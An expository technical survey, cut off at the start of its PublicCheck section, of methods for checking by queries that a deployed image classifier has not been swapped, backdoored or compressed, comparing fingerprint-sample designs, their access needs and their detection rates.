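# Checking that a deployed classifier is unchanged, with a substitute model or a few reference samples

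## What a third party checks, and what it may know about the model

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs of road signs into "stop", "yield" and "speed limit 60". Suppose a company trains one, an auditor tests and approves it, and the company then puts it on a cloud firm's servers, where car makers send it images and receive labels. A year later, a regulator or one of the car makers wants to check whether the deployed model is still the one that passed the audit, which researchers call integrity verification. Neither can open the model file, only send images and read the labels that come back, so they try to choose images whose labels would probably differ if anyone had altered the model.

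Hosted classifiers change while people are using them. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) compared the accuracy of commercial services on the same data in April 2020 and April 2021 and found substantial shifts. *HAPI* (2022), which followed such services until 2022, reports that a Microsoft service for reading emotions from faces changed about 3% of its predictions on one dataset while its accuracy hardly moved. Simply repeating an accuracy test would have missed that change. Both papers attribute the shifts to the vendors' own updates.

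### The parties, and the trouble with a hash

The original model is the classifier that the auditor approved. The deployed model is the one that answers queries, and it may or may not be the original. The provider runs the deployed model and controls its answers. The verifier, here usually a third party, checks it. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) describes a market with a developer who trains the model, an agent who resells it without seeing its internals, the provider, and clients who pay for predictions. Any of them might want to check the deployed model, so Wang and colleagues add an independent server that makes the test inputs, stores them and releases them for a fee.

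An intruder can swap the model file during the upload or in storage, possibly without the provider's knowledge. The provider can also swap it on purpose, most plausibly to save money.

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and practically any edit to the file produces a different string. An auditor can record the model's hash at approval and ask for it again later, but a match doesn't show that the approved model is producing the answers, because the provider computes the later hash and chooses which file to use. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018), an early statement of the problem for neural networks in the cloud, points out that a dishonest provider could even return the whole original model on request while serving a different one to the public. In hardware attestation, a protected processor signs a statement of what it is running, which does tie the check to the answers. *Are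 You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) rates this the most robust option for language-model services, though it depends on the provider's equipment.

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list as an open research question how anyone can verify that the deployed model is the version an auditor examined. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) connect this question to what they call the edit problem, in which whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before passing it on and the recipient cannot tell. They suggest a trusted registry of audited models, together with cryptographic evidence that a given prediction came from a registered model.

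Reuel and colleagues discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that it used certain weights without revealing them, but note that the computation required is still a barrier for larger models. They also discuss certificates from secure hardware, which would require all evaluation and serving to happen inside that hardware. They add that a provider may update a model more often than anyone audits it. Both methods need the provider's cooperation. The main appeal of testing by queries is that it needs only the service the provider already sells.

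If the service always gives the same answer to the same input, a single changed label shows that something has changed. Matching labels make a change less likely but cannot rule it out. The test also assumes a single fixed classifier, but Reuel and colleagues observe that many current AI systems combine several models and filters that change throughout the system's life.

### What might have changed

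A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a classifier return an attacker's chosen label whenever a certain trigger appears in the input, without changing its other answers. He and colleagues give the example of a tampered face recogniser that identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as the same man. *BDFirewall* (2025) notes that an honest provider can train a backdoored model by accident, on poisoned data from someone else. A provider can also be tempted to compress a model so that it needs less storage and computing. Pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. He and colleagues cite a well-known image network that compression made 49 times smaller with a 0.33% loss in accuracy, and a customer who pays for the full model would hardly notice the difference.

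Few ordinary test images expose such changes. Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, put backdoors into three image classifiers and ran 150 random validation images through each. The backdoors changed 0.86% of the predicted labels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They changed 3.2% on flowers and none on traffic signs.

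So the verifier needs better inputs, and many methods look for them near the classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which it is tied between two or more classes. Altering the weights shifts the boundary, usually only a little, so an image very close to it may change label while an image far from it keeps its label. He and colleagues instead search for inputs whose outputs change most when the weights change slightly. Fingerprint samples are test inputs that the designer has chosen in either way, because their labels are likely to change if the model does, and stored with the original model's labels.

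### Two moments that "black-box" confuses

The verifier often designs the fingerprint samples months before running the test, and can know very different things about the model at each stage. Design happens around the time the developer seeks the auditor's approval, when the developer may be willing to share information about the model. The test happens later, when the provider may want to hide a change to the model.

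The usual terms for access to a model blur the difference between designing a check and running it. White-box access means access to the model's weights and gradients, while black-box access, or query access, means sending inputs and reading outputs. He and colleagues say their method needs only black-box access to the deployed model, which is true of running the check. To design the samples, however, their customer uses a complete local copy of the original model, including its gradients. Wang and colleagues use "black-box" for both designing and running the check, and say so explicitly. Two methods can therefore both be called black-box even though only one requires the developer to hand over the weights.

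Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024), in *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, classify methods by whether they need the model's weights to generate the samples and whether they need them to detect a change. They found no work on methods that need the weights only for detection. Methods that need them at both stages, such as those that hide a hash in the model's parameters, are of no use here, because the provider would again choose which file to show. The remaining methods differ in what the designer must have, but all of them check the model through queries alone. The hardest version of the test uses only the top-1 label, which is the most likely class without any score.

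| What the designer has | What it is good for |
|---|---|
| The original model's weights | Exact gradients (how far an output moves when a pixel or a weight moves) and unlimited trials on a private copy |
| Query access to the original, with scores | The gap between the two leading classes for any input, and so whether a small edit brings it nearer the boundary |
| Query access to the original, labels only | Which side of the boundary an input lies on, but not how far away |
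| A substitute model, trained for the same task on similar data | Exact gradients, but of another model whose boundary runs somewhere else |
| A few reference samples, genuine inputs from the original's data distribution | Realistic starting points, with no information about the boundary until someone queries a model |

The rows can combine, so they don't form a strict ranking. PublicCheck has one version that uses a few reference samples and another that uses a substitute model. The few-sample version also needs the original model's class probabilities, because its search minimises a quantity that contains them. This requirement is easy to miss because the later test uses only top-1 labels.

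In every row, somebody must still run the original model on each finished sample at least once, because the verifier has to store the label the model gives it.

A verifier's knowledge of the data is separate from its knowledge of the model. It may have the weights but no genuine images, or thousands of images but no weights. Methods that generate realistic test images from a few samples may also need far more data than those samples.

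A method may also depend on knowing how the model is likely to be modified, which is easier to overlook. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) puts five methods through the same tests. One of them, MiSentry, optimises its samples so that the original model and a collection of modified copies disagree on them. The designer chooses those modifications, and good results against the collection may not carry over if the provider changes the model in some other way.

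### How many samples a check needs

Let p be the sensitivity of the samples, the probability that a sample's predicted label changes when someone modifies the model. One sample misses the modification with probability 1 − p. If n samples are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance that at least one label changes is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For 95% detection, (1 − p)^n must be at most 0.05, so n is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. This gives 59 samples at p = 0.05 (rounded up from 58.4) and 5 at p = 0.5 (rounded up from 4.3).

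The formula assumes that samples are independent, which measurements by Gao, Tang and colleagues allow us to check roughly. With an older boundary-seeking method on CIFAR-10, a single sample exposed a backdoor 62.46% of the time and a random pair 86.13% of the time, close to the 85.9% the formula predicts for a pair. The fit is looser on traffic signs, where the figure for pairs was 73.66% against a predicted 71.3%. Samples can also be made dependent on purpose to improve detection. Gao's group builds pairs that straddle the boundary, so that a shift in either direction should change the classification of one of them, and these pairs caught the CIFAR-10 backdoor 99.59% of the time. Other kinds of dependence make samples less useful. Twenty near-copies of one image all test the same spot, so together they detect little more than one would.

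A bigger difficulty is that p depends on both the samples and the modification, so Hoque and colleagues define sensitivity over a stated range of modifications. Averaging over that range is harmless when describing a single sample, but using the average in the formula is a mistake.

Suppose half of all modifications have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0. The mean is 0.25, for which the formula gives 76% detection with five samples. But five samples catch 97% of the modifications in the first half and none in the second, so the true average is 48%. With eleven samples, the formula gives 96%, while the true average is just under 50%, which no number of samples can exceed. The formula at the mean overstates average detection whenever p varies between modifications and n is above one, because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p.

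Real sensitivities vary widely. For each of nine combinations of network and dataset, Hoque and colleagues made 30 modified models, five for each of six kinds of modification, and counted how often labels changed. The last column below applies the formula to their rates for PublicCheck samples.

| Modification | Labels changed, ordinary images | Labels changed, PublicCheck samples | PublicCheck samples for 95% detection |
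|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of the last layer | 0.24% | 2.46% | 121 |
| Retraining to mislabel one chosen image | 0.86% | 5.61% | 52 |
| Up to five flipped bits in the stored weights | 2.33% | 25.74% | 11 |
| Pruning (5% to 40% of weights) | 11.61% | 40.84% | 6 |
| Backdoor | 6.44% | 49.76% | 5 |
| Quantization (8 to 4 bits) | 21.09% | 51.72% | 5 |

Nine samples, the number suggested by PublicCheck's overall average rate of 29.35%, would be enough to detect a backdoor or heavy compression, but far too few to detect a light retraining of the last layer. Even the counts in the table are probably too low. Each rate is itself an average over nine combinations and five modified models, and because the required count is convex in the rate, averaging within a row also understates it.

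A cautious verifier may want to see several changed labels before accusing the provider. The number of changes among n independent samples follows a binomial distribution, and Hoque and colleagues use a threshold of ten. Ordinary images changed label about 7% of the time overall, and they calculate that 221 queries with such images would produce ten changes with 95% probability. The 7% rate is pooled over all the modified models, so 221 queries are too few for modifications that change labels less often. When only the last layer was trained further, ordinary images changed label 0.24% of the time, and ten changes would take more than 4,000 queries on average. All these counts also assume that the provider uses the same model for test inputs as for other users' inputs, and Hoque and colleagues found that a dishonest provider can often recognise test inputs.

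## Sensitive-sample fingerprinting with the original model's weights

A verifier who has the original model's weights can adjust an image until the model's answer is as sensitive as possible to small changes in those weights. He, Zhang and Lee turned this idea into a working check in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), building on their 2018 preprint, VerIDeep. Bai, He and colleagues credit them with pioneering the use of fingerprints to test for tampering in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (2024), and report that their own method, which also needs the weights, does better.

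### From a change in the weights to a search over images

Let f_i(W, x) be the probability that a model with weights W gives to class i for image x, and let Δ be the change that somebody makes to the weights. The verifier wants an image whose probabilities differ as much as possible before and after the change, but it doesn't know Δ. He and colleagues therefore start from a first-order expansion, which treats the output as a straight line over a short distance:

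f_i(W + Δ, x) ≈ f_i(W, x) + g_i · Δ

Here g_i is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, a list that holds one derivative per weight. The output moves by about g_i · Δ, and the square of that movement is

(g_i · Δ)² = ‖g_i‖² ‖Δ‖² cos² θ_i,

where θ_i is the angle between the gradient and the change. The verifier can compute ‖g_i‖² but not the other two factors, so He and colleagues drop them and look for the image that maximises

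S(x) = Σ_i ‖g_i‖².

They call S the sensitivity, though it measures the size of a derivative and not the probability p that a label changes.

They also write that the squared movement is proportional to ‖g_i‖². This is true on average if Δ is equally likely to point in any direction, but a real attack has a particular direction. If Δ is orthogonal to every g_i, the output doesn't change to first order, however large S is. The linear approximation also gets worse as the change grows, and compression and backdoor training can both make large changes. The derivation is a good reason to try the method, but only experiments can show whether it catches real modifications.

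The search starts from a genuine image x₀. Every pixel must stay between 0 and 255, and the distance from x₀ must not exceed a small limit ε, so that the provider cannot easily spot the image as a test. Each step computes how S changes with each pixel, moves the pixels in the direction that raises S, and clips any that leave the permitted range. The search stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the image exceeds the distance limit. Since S already consists of derivatives, each step differentiates the model twice, first with respect to the weights and then with respect to the pixels. Generating a sample took 3.2 seconds on average on one graphics card. When He and colleagues removed the distance limit, S rose steeply and then levelled off, while artefacts built up in the image.

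A search of this kind can stop at a nearby peak and miss a higher one. Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, object that it depends on the starting image and needs a convex search space, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. They argue that a sample only has to be sensitive enough to reveal an attack, not the best one possible. They use a constraint solver instead, a program that looks for any image meeting a list of conditions. Their solver also needs the weights. It found suitable images for several small networks in under five minutes each, but ran out of resources on a network with layers of 90, 60, 30 and 1 neurons.

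In their experiments He and colleagues count only the last layer's weights in W, because every attack they knew of had to change that layer. This makes S easy to interpret. Write h_j for the signals entering the last layer and q_i for the class probabilities. Leaving out the bias terms, and assuming the usual softmax function that turns scores into probabilities,

S = (Σ h_j²) × (Σ q_i² − 2 Σ q_i³ + (Σ q_i²)²).

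The first factor is larger for images that send stronger signals into the last layer. The second factor is zero when the model is certain of one class, and reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the model splits its probability evenly between two classes. The search therefore tends to push images towards the decision boundary, even though it has no explicit term for the boundary.

### An example with two weights

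Suppose a classifier has two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −2. It converts s into a probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the image is a stop sign, and outputs "stop" if q is above 0.5 and "yield" otherwise. The gradient of q with respect to the two weights is q(1 − q) times (x₁, x₂), so S is q²(1 − q)²(x₁² + x₂²). Now suppose somebody lowers w₁ from 2 to 1.8.

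| Input (x₁, x₂) | q before | S | q after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0.1) | 0.858 | 0.015 | 0.832 | stop, then stop |
| B: (1, 0.95) | 0.525 | 0.118 | 0.475 | stop, then yield |
| C: (0, 0.05) | 0.475 | 0.0002 | 0.475 | yield, then yield |

Input B has nearly eight times the S of input A, and only B changes label. Input C is as close to a tie as B, since their scores are −0.1 and 0.1, but C's first pixel is black. The model therefore multiplies w₁ by zero, and no change in w₁ can affect the answer. An image near the boundary can reveal a changed weight only if it also uses that weight.

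Even with B, a verifier that sees only the top-1 label can miss a change. If w₁ rises to 2.2, q goes from 0.525 to 0.574 and the label stays "stop". To notice this, the verifier would need either the probabilities or another sample on the other side of the boundary.

### Covering as many neurons as possible

Input C also illustrates a common problem in larger networks. Many neurons use the ReLU function, which passes positive signals on and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's output is zero for an image, every weight leading out of it multiplies zero, so changing those weights doesn't affect that image's label.

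To deal with this, He and colleagues make a large stock of samples, 500 in the 2019 experiments, and choose a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so they use a greedy rule. They first pick the sample that activates the most neurons, then keep adding the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered, until the verifier has as many samples as it wants to send.

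In the 2018 preprint, He and colleagues show ten samples chosen this way for a face recogniser, which together activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons (80.5%). Changing only the weights leading out of the other neurons would leave all ten labels the same. Selecting samples this way still improved detection. For traffic signs with a poisoned "stop" class, two ordinary images exposed the modification 10.6% of the time, two sensitive samples drawn at random from the stock did so 92.9% of the time, and two chosen by neuron coverage did so almost every time.

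### What the experiments found

He and colleagues tested four modifications, all on image classifiers that were small for their time or, in the case of the face recogniser, already several years old. They counted a detection when at least one sample's top-1 label differed from the original model's. The table converts their miss rates into detection rates.

| Modification | Data and network | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 8 samples |
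|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor set off by a trigger | VGG-Face, 16 layers | 94.07% | 99.78% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Poisoning: "stop" read as any other sign | German traffic signs, 7 layers | 87.74% | 99.96% | 99.99% | 100.00% |
| Poisoning: "stop" read as "speed limit 100" | German traffic signs, 7 layers | 97.80% | 99.99% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Weights stored in a quarter of the space | CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 51.07% | 84.44% | 95.28% | 99.96% |

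The compressed network was the hardest to detect, and its accuracy fell only from 87.59% to 86.94%. A single sample detected it about half the time, which would make sense if rounding the weights moved each sample across the boundary or away from it roughly at random.

The table supports the abstract's claim of detection above 99.95% for all these attacks, with three samples for the first three rows and eight for compression. But the percentages are averages over 10,000 repeats, which presumably reused samples already made. At 3.2 seconds per sample, making a fresh stock of 500 for each repeat would have taken about six months on the machine described. He and colleagues don't report how many separately modified models they tested, so 99.96% mostly measures how often randomly drawn samples detect the modifications tested. It is weak evidence about the next backdoor or compressed copy, whose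 sensitivity p may be quite different.

The paper also reports needing up to 103 times (one hundred and three, not 10³) fewer queries than with ordinary images. This figure comes from the second kind of poisoning, where reaching a miss rate of one in a hundred million took 309 ordinary images or 3 chosen samples. Few verifiers need a miss rate that low. For a miss rate of 1%, detecting the same attack takes 77 ordinary images or 2 chosen samples, detecting compression takes 126 or 8, and detecting the backdoor takes 21 or 2. These savings are useful on a service that charges per query.

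The query counts also conflict with the detection rates for compression. According to the counts, eight samples bring the miss rate to 1% and 18 are needed to reach 0.1%, but according to the detection rates, eight samples miss only 0.04%. They can't both be right for the same samples and compressed model. If the query counts are correct, detection above 99.95% would take between 18 and 25 samples.

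Detection usually improved a lot when the service returned more than its top label. In the preprint, one sample was enough to detect each of the four modifications in every trial if the service returned its three most likely classes in order. Returning all class probabilities, rounded to two decimal places, helped less consistently. Compared with the top label alone, it raised the one-sample detection rate for the backdoor from 94.1% to 100%. For compression, the rate reached only 71.21%, up from 50.29%, because rounding hid many of the small differences.

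He and colleagues also tried changing weights at random, using a single-layer network that recognises 40 people from the AT&T face dataset. They added noise with a standard deviation of one to a chosen share of the weights. When they altered 1% of the weights, they caught over 95% of the changed models. Noise of that size is large compared with the weights of most trained networks, so the test gives little evidence about whether the method catches slight adjustments. The search also made the faces brighter, and many pixels reached the maximum of 255. This follows from the formula for S, because the pixels in a single-layer network are the signals entering the last layer.

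A provider that knows the method might try to train the modified model to pass. To test this, He and colleagues generated sensitive samples from the original model, retrained the poisoned models on them, and then ran the check with different samples. The retraining made the modifications easier to detect because it moved the weights further from the original. With one sample, the miss rate fell from 12.26% to 4.82% for the first kind of poisoning and from 2.20% to 0.02% for the second. The experiment did not test a provider that obtains the verifier's own samples. Such a provider could store the right answers.

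### When a changed label is a false alarm

He and colleagues guarantee zero false positives under two assumptions. One is that every change counts as a breach. They concede in the preprint that the check cannot distinguish tampering from a harmless update, so the customer must make new samples whenever it updates its own model. A regulator that allows small security fixes but forbids replacing the model with a cheaper one would get the same alarm for both.

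The other assumption is that the original model always gives the same answer to the same image. Docena and colleagues say this is "not quite true", because computers round decimal numbers and the rounding depends on the hardware and software. They propose raising an alarm only when a probability moves by at least one percentage point. On a tiny network that separates stop signs from speed limits, a backdoor moved the probability for one of their samples by 7.44 points, while storing the weights at a different precision moved it by less than a thousandth of a point. The threshold easily separates these two changes, but the verifier needs probabilities to apply it. With only top-1 labels, rounding can flip the label of a sample very near the boundary, and the verifier cannot see how small the change in probability was.

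Researchers have produced such flips deliberately. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) introduced boundary images for which the same model predicts different labels on different machines, so the label alone can distinguish the machines. *iNNformant* (2021) started from 400 test images in each of two standard datasets and found natural-looking images whose labels identify the type of processor. These were harder to find than images that fool a model.

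More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an operation that, under certain conditions, gave three different results over 10,000 runs on identical inputs on AMD hardware but consistent results on NVIDIA hardware. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran medical models with the same weights on a single graphics card and on several cards working together. They searched for slightly altered images that the single card classified correctly and the group of cards did not. The search succeeded on 21% to 43% of the images for the single-modality vision models, which include the small classifier ResNet-18.

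These searches targeted hardware differences, so fingerprint samples should flip much less often. But a provider that moves an approved model to new machines could still trigger an alarm without changing the weights. A designer can reduce the risk by running every candidate on several kinds of hardware and discarding those whose label varies. This will remove some of the candidates closest to the boundary, which are often the best at detecting small changes.

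### Who can use the method

Designing the samples requires a complete local copy of the original model, and He and colleagues say that hashing makes the same assumption. The comparison is fair for their customer, who already has the model it uploads, but less fair for an outside verifier. A developer can publish a hash without showing anybody the weights, whereas an outsider needs the model itself to search for samples.

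A reseller often cannot get the original model's weights, and Wang and colleagues mention two other obstacles. The model may be delivered as an executable file, which the verifier can run any number of times but cannot use to compute gradients. The vendor may also encrypt the model so that only its own software can open it, which leaves the verifier with much the same problem.

The remaining case is a model without useful gradients, such as a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions like whether a pixel is brighter than 0.4. Moving that threshold to 0.41 abruptly changes the answer for the few images where the pixel's brightness is between the two values, and has no effect on the rest. The derivative with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere, so S is also zero and gives the search no direction to follow, even if the verifier has the complete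 model.

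## Search by queries alone, without gradients

A verifier that cannot inspect the original model's weights may still be able to query the model while designing the check. The search by He and colleagues relies on how the output would change if the weights changed. The verifier cannot measure this by querying a model whose weights stay fixed, only how the output changes when the image changes. The verifier therefore has to look for images near the decision boundary and hope that a modification will shift the boundary past them.

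This is much easier if the answers include scores. Suppose the model gives an image a probability of 0.60 for "stop" and 0.40 for "yield". If darkening one corner changes these to 0.55 and 0.45, the edit has moved the image nearer the boundary, and the verifier can continue in that direction. If the service returns only labels, the answer is "stop" both times. In research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong, an attack is called "score-based" if the attacker sees the output layer and "decision-based" if the attacker sees only the predicted label (*BO-DBA*, 2021).

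Several methods from 2019 to 2023 are described as "black-box" or "decision-based", but most need the model's weights or gradients to design the samples.

### Markers, with and without the weights

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, call their fingerprint samples markers. They define the sensitivity of a set of markers as the probability that at least one changes label after a modification. If each of n markers changes label independently with probability p, the sensitivity is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A sensitivity of 99% then takes 7 markers at p = 0.5 and 459 at p = 0.01 (Le Merrer and Trédan round down to 6 and 458). Fewer markers are better, and the ideal would be a single marker that changes label under every possible modification. They consider it very unlikely that anyone could find one with the current understanding of neural networks, so they compare four ways of building a set.

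Two of these methods choose markers without any knowledge of the model, which only has to label them afterwards. SM, short for "strawman", picks test images at random. GRID makes noise images by setting each pixel to black or white at random. It relies on the idea that training constrains the decision boundary tightly near real images but only loosely elsewhere, so a modification that preserves accuracy may still move the boundary a long way among noise images.

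WGHT and BADV need the model itself. WGHT adds a small random amount to every weight and keeps the test images whose labels change. It uses no gradients, so a similar method could work for a decision tree by slightly changing its thresholds. BADV makes adversarial examples with a standard method that shifts every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. Le Merrer and Trédan choose a shift just large enough to produce the markers they need, so the images end up barely across the boundary.

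They tested sets of 100 markers on three small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The modifications were quantization, pruning, brief retraining, and adding a watermark that lets the owner prove the model is theirs. Each modification changed the labels of fewer than 2% of the random test images. BADV did best on average, and in one case 86% of its markers changed label. GRID came second without using any of the weights, ahead of WGHT, which uses all of them.

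GRID also did well against a publicly available backdoor for an MNIST network. The backdoor changed the network's labels for about 45% of GRID's noise images, compared with 5% of test images. If markers respond independently, ten noise images would detect this backdoor more than 99% of the time, and ten test images about 42% of the time.

These results suggest that a verifier loses little by not having the weights, but Le Merrer and Trédan ran GRID only on MNIST. For five larger networks, they compared WGHT only with random test images. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023) later used random noise as a baseline in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* and got much worse results. None of their noise images changed label on MNIST or on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, between 0% and 15% changed. They used different networks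 and some very slight modifications, so both sets of results may be correct. But a verifier can't assume that noise will work on a new model, and a provider could easily recognise noise images.

Even WGHT missed very small modifications. When Le Merrer and Trédan set only the weights below 0.004 to zero in one MNIST network, its accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points, or two images in 10,000. None of the 100 markers changed label, whether they came from WGHT or from the random test images.

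### Bayesian optimization in a smaller space

Bayesian optimization searches for the highest value of a quantity using few measurements and no gradients. The verifier measures the quantity for a few images and fits a statistical model to the results. For every unmeasured image, this model gives a predicted value and an uncertainty. The verifier then picks the next image using a rule that favours both high predictions and high uncertainty. One common rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction and picks the image with the highest total. If image A has a prediction of 5 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and image B has a prediction of 4 with an uncertainty of 2, then with a multiple of 1 the totals are 5.1 for A and 6 for B. The verifier therefore measures B, updates the model and repeats.

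This usually works badly when there are many numbers to choose, and even an MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. In *Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization* (2019), Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues reduce that number with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. Their method, Bayesian Compromise Detection, searches over these lists. Their published code uses a local copy of the original model and its training data, which is far more than query access. The same researchers returned to the problem in *Verification of integrity of deployed deep learning models using Bayesian Optimization* (2022), which Yin and colleagues also class as white-box at the design stage.

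Phan-Trong, Tran-The and Gupta (2023), in *NeuralBO*, avoid the autoencoder. They search over images of 7 × 7 pixels, so they have only 49 numbers to choose, and enlarge the best ones to 28 × 28. This limits the search to coarse images, but it needs no image generator or natural images. They also train a small neural network to predict the quantity they are maximising. It replaces the usual statistical model, a Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

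To test the samples, they added random noise to every weight of an MNIST classifier and repeated this to get 1,000 modified models. With at least 8 samples, they detected nearly 90% of the modified models, more than with the other search methods they tried.

However, the noise was strong enough to lower the classifier's accuracy from 93% to 87.73% on average, so at least 5.27% of ordinary test images changed label. At that rate, 8 independent test images would detect about 35% of the modified models, and 43 would detect 90%, so the search saved the verifier at most about 35 queries per check. He et al. report better detection with eight samples, but they tested other networks and modifications, so the difference doesn't measure what the verifier loses by searching without pixel gradients.

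The experiment also provides little evidence about what a verifier could do without the weights. Phan-Trong and colleagues maximise the size of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, and He and colleagues' S is essentially the square of that size, so every measurement requires the model file. The "black box" in Phan-Trong and colleagues' paper is the gradient size, which the optimizer can evaluate without access to how it is computed.

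A verifier who can see the classifier's scores could keep the same search but measure, for example, the gap between the two highest-scoring classes, which takes one query per image. PublicCheck's few-sample version also uses class probabilities, which guide its search through the compressed space of an image generator.

### Making the model undecided between all classes

Yin and colleagues start from the observation that a network repeatedly learns and forgets some of its training images. The network's probabilities for these images are unusually even across the classes. Such images are hard to collect without watching the training, so Yin and colleagues alter ordinary training images until the finished model gives similarly even probabilities. If p_i is the probability of class i and there are n classes, they minimise

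D(p) = Σ_i p_i (p_i − 1/n)².

They call D the variance, although it weights each class by its own probability. It is zero only when every class has probability 1/n. For ten classes, D is 0.81 when one class has all the probability and 0.16 when two classes split it evenly, so the search continues past a two-way tie. In one CIFAR-10 example, the probability was concentrated on one class at the start, split among four after 500 steps and spread across all ten at the end.

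He and colleagues' S favours a different kind of image. The part of S that depends on the class probabilities peaks at 0.25 when two classes tie, and is only 0.09 when ten classes are equally likely. S measures how fast the probabilities change, but whether the label changes also depends on how many classes have probabilities close to the highest. If a modification pushes a two-way tie in a random direction, the label changes about half the time. With a ten-way tie, nine of the ten classes would give a new label, so the rate could approach 90%.

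The measured rates often exceeded 50%. The table gives the share of labels that changed under the smallest modifications Yin and colleagues tested, using 100 altered images and one network per dataset.

| Data | Light retraining, ordinary images | Light retraining, altered images | Noise in the weights, ordinary images | Noise in the weights, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | 0.06% | 74% | 0.00% | 82% |
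| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 1.21% | 75% | 0.05% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 4.91% | 83% | 2.12% | 56% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 2.90% | 50% | 1.47% | 22% |

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 on CIFAR-100 and 0.0001 on the other datasets. Yin and colleagues did not test backdoors. They argue that light retraining on clean data is a stricter test. That argument is reasonable for the size of the change but not for its direction.

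Saving the TinyImageNet samples as ordinary image files could erase much of the alteration. Yin and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 55 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 0.45 brightness levels per pixel on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and ordinary image files store only whole levels. The paper doesn't discuss this problem. A verifier should save each image first and then record the original model's label for the saved version.

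### What "decision-based" leaves out

Yin and colleagues call their method decision-based and say it relies only on the predicted probabilities. In *BO-DBA*'s terms, that would make it score-based. In fact it needs even more than scores, because each step is

x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓD),

where ∇ₓD is the gradient of D with respect to the pixels and ε is the size of the step. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would increase D.) A service that returns probabilities does not return this gradient. Yin and colleagues presumably computed it by running backwards through the network, since 10,000 steps on a TinyImageNet image took them about 160 seconds, or 16 milliseconds each.

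A verifier who can see D's scores could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the scores change. A TinyImageNet image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, so each step would take 12,289 queries, including one for the unchanged image. Ten thousand steps would take about 123 million queries for a single sample, which would cost about $123,000 at $1 per 1,000 queries. The verifier could use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once in random patterns, but the estimate would be noisier. If the service rounds its probabilities, small edits may not change them.

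The next table shows what each method needs at the design stage. All of them can run the later check with labels only.

| Method | What the designer needs from the model | Evaluations of the original model | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM | Labels | 1 per marker | 1 per marker |
| GRID | Labels | 1 per marker | None |
| WGHT | Weights and labels | 1 per test image, plus 1 on the perturbed copy | 10,000, which gave just over 100 markers |
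| BADV | Pixel gradients | About 2 per test image for each size of shift | 10,000, which gave at least 200 markers |
| Bayesian Compromise Detection | A local copy of the model | Repeated during the search | The training data |
| NeuralBO | Gradients with respect to the weights | 1 per image tried, total not stated | None |
| Yin and colleagues | Scores and pixel gradients | Up to 10,000 steps per sample | 1 training image per sample |

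If the service returns only labels at the design stage, the verifier cannot calculate D. Estimating a gradient from the labels doesn't help, because changing one pixel slightly almost never changes the label. The estimate is then zero and gives the search no direction.

The verifier can still find the boundary by bisection. It takes two natural images, one that the model labels "stop" and one that it labels "yield", and blends them half and half. If the model labels the blend "stop", there is a boundary between the blend and the "yield" image. Otherwise there is one between the blend and the "stop" image. The verifier then blends the two images on either side of that boundary and repeats the test. Ten queries narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original size.

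Blending two images takes far fewer queries than estimating gradients from scores, but the result looks like a double exposure, which a provider might recognise. The blend usually lies between only two classes, so a random shift in the boundary would change its label about half the time. The verifier also cannot tell from the label how quickly the probabilities change around the image, so it cannot pick out the blends that would respond most to a modification.

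## PublicCheck with a few reference samples

PublicCheck also starts from a few genuine images, but it approaches the decision boundary by making small changes of the kind that separate one real image from another, such as a thicker pen stroke or a slightly different skin texture. A half-and-half blend of two road signs may lie on the boundary, but it wouldn't look like a real photograph. Wang and colleagues presented PublicCheck at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. *Integrity Fingerprinting of DNN with Double Black-box Design and Verification* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the same method in full.

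### From a reference sample to a fingerprint sample

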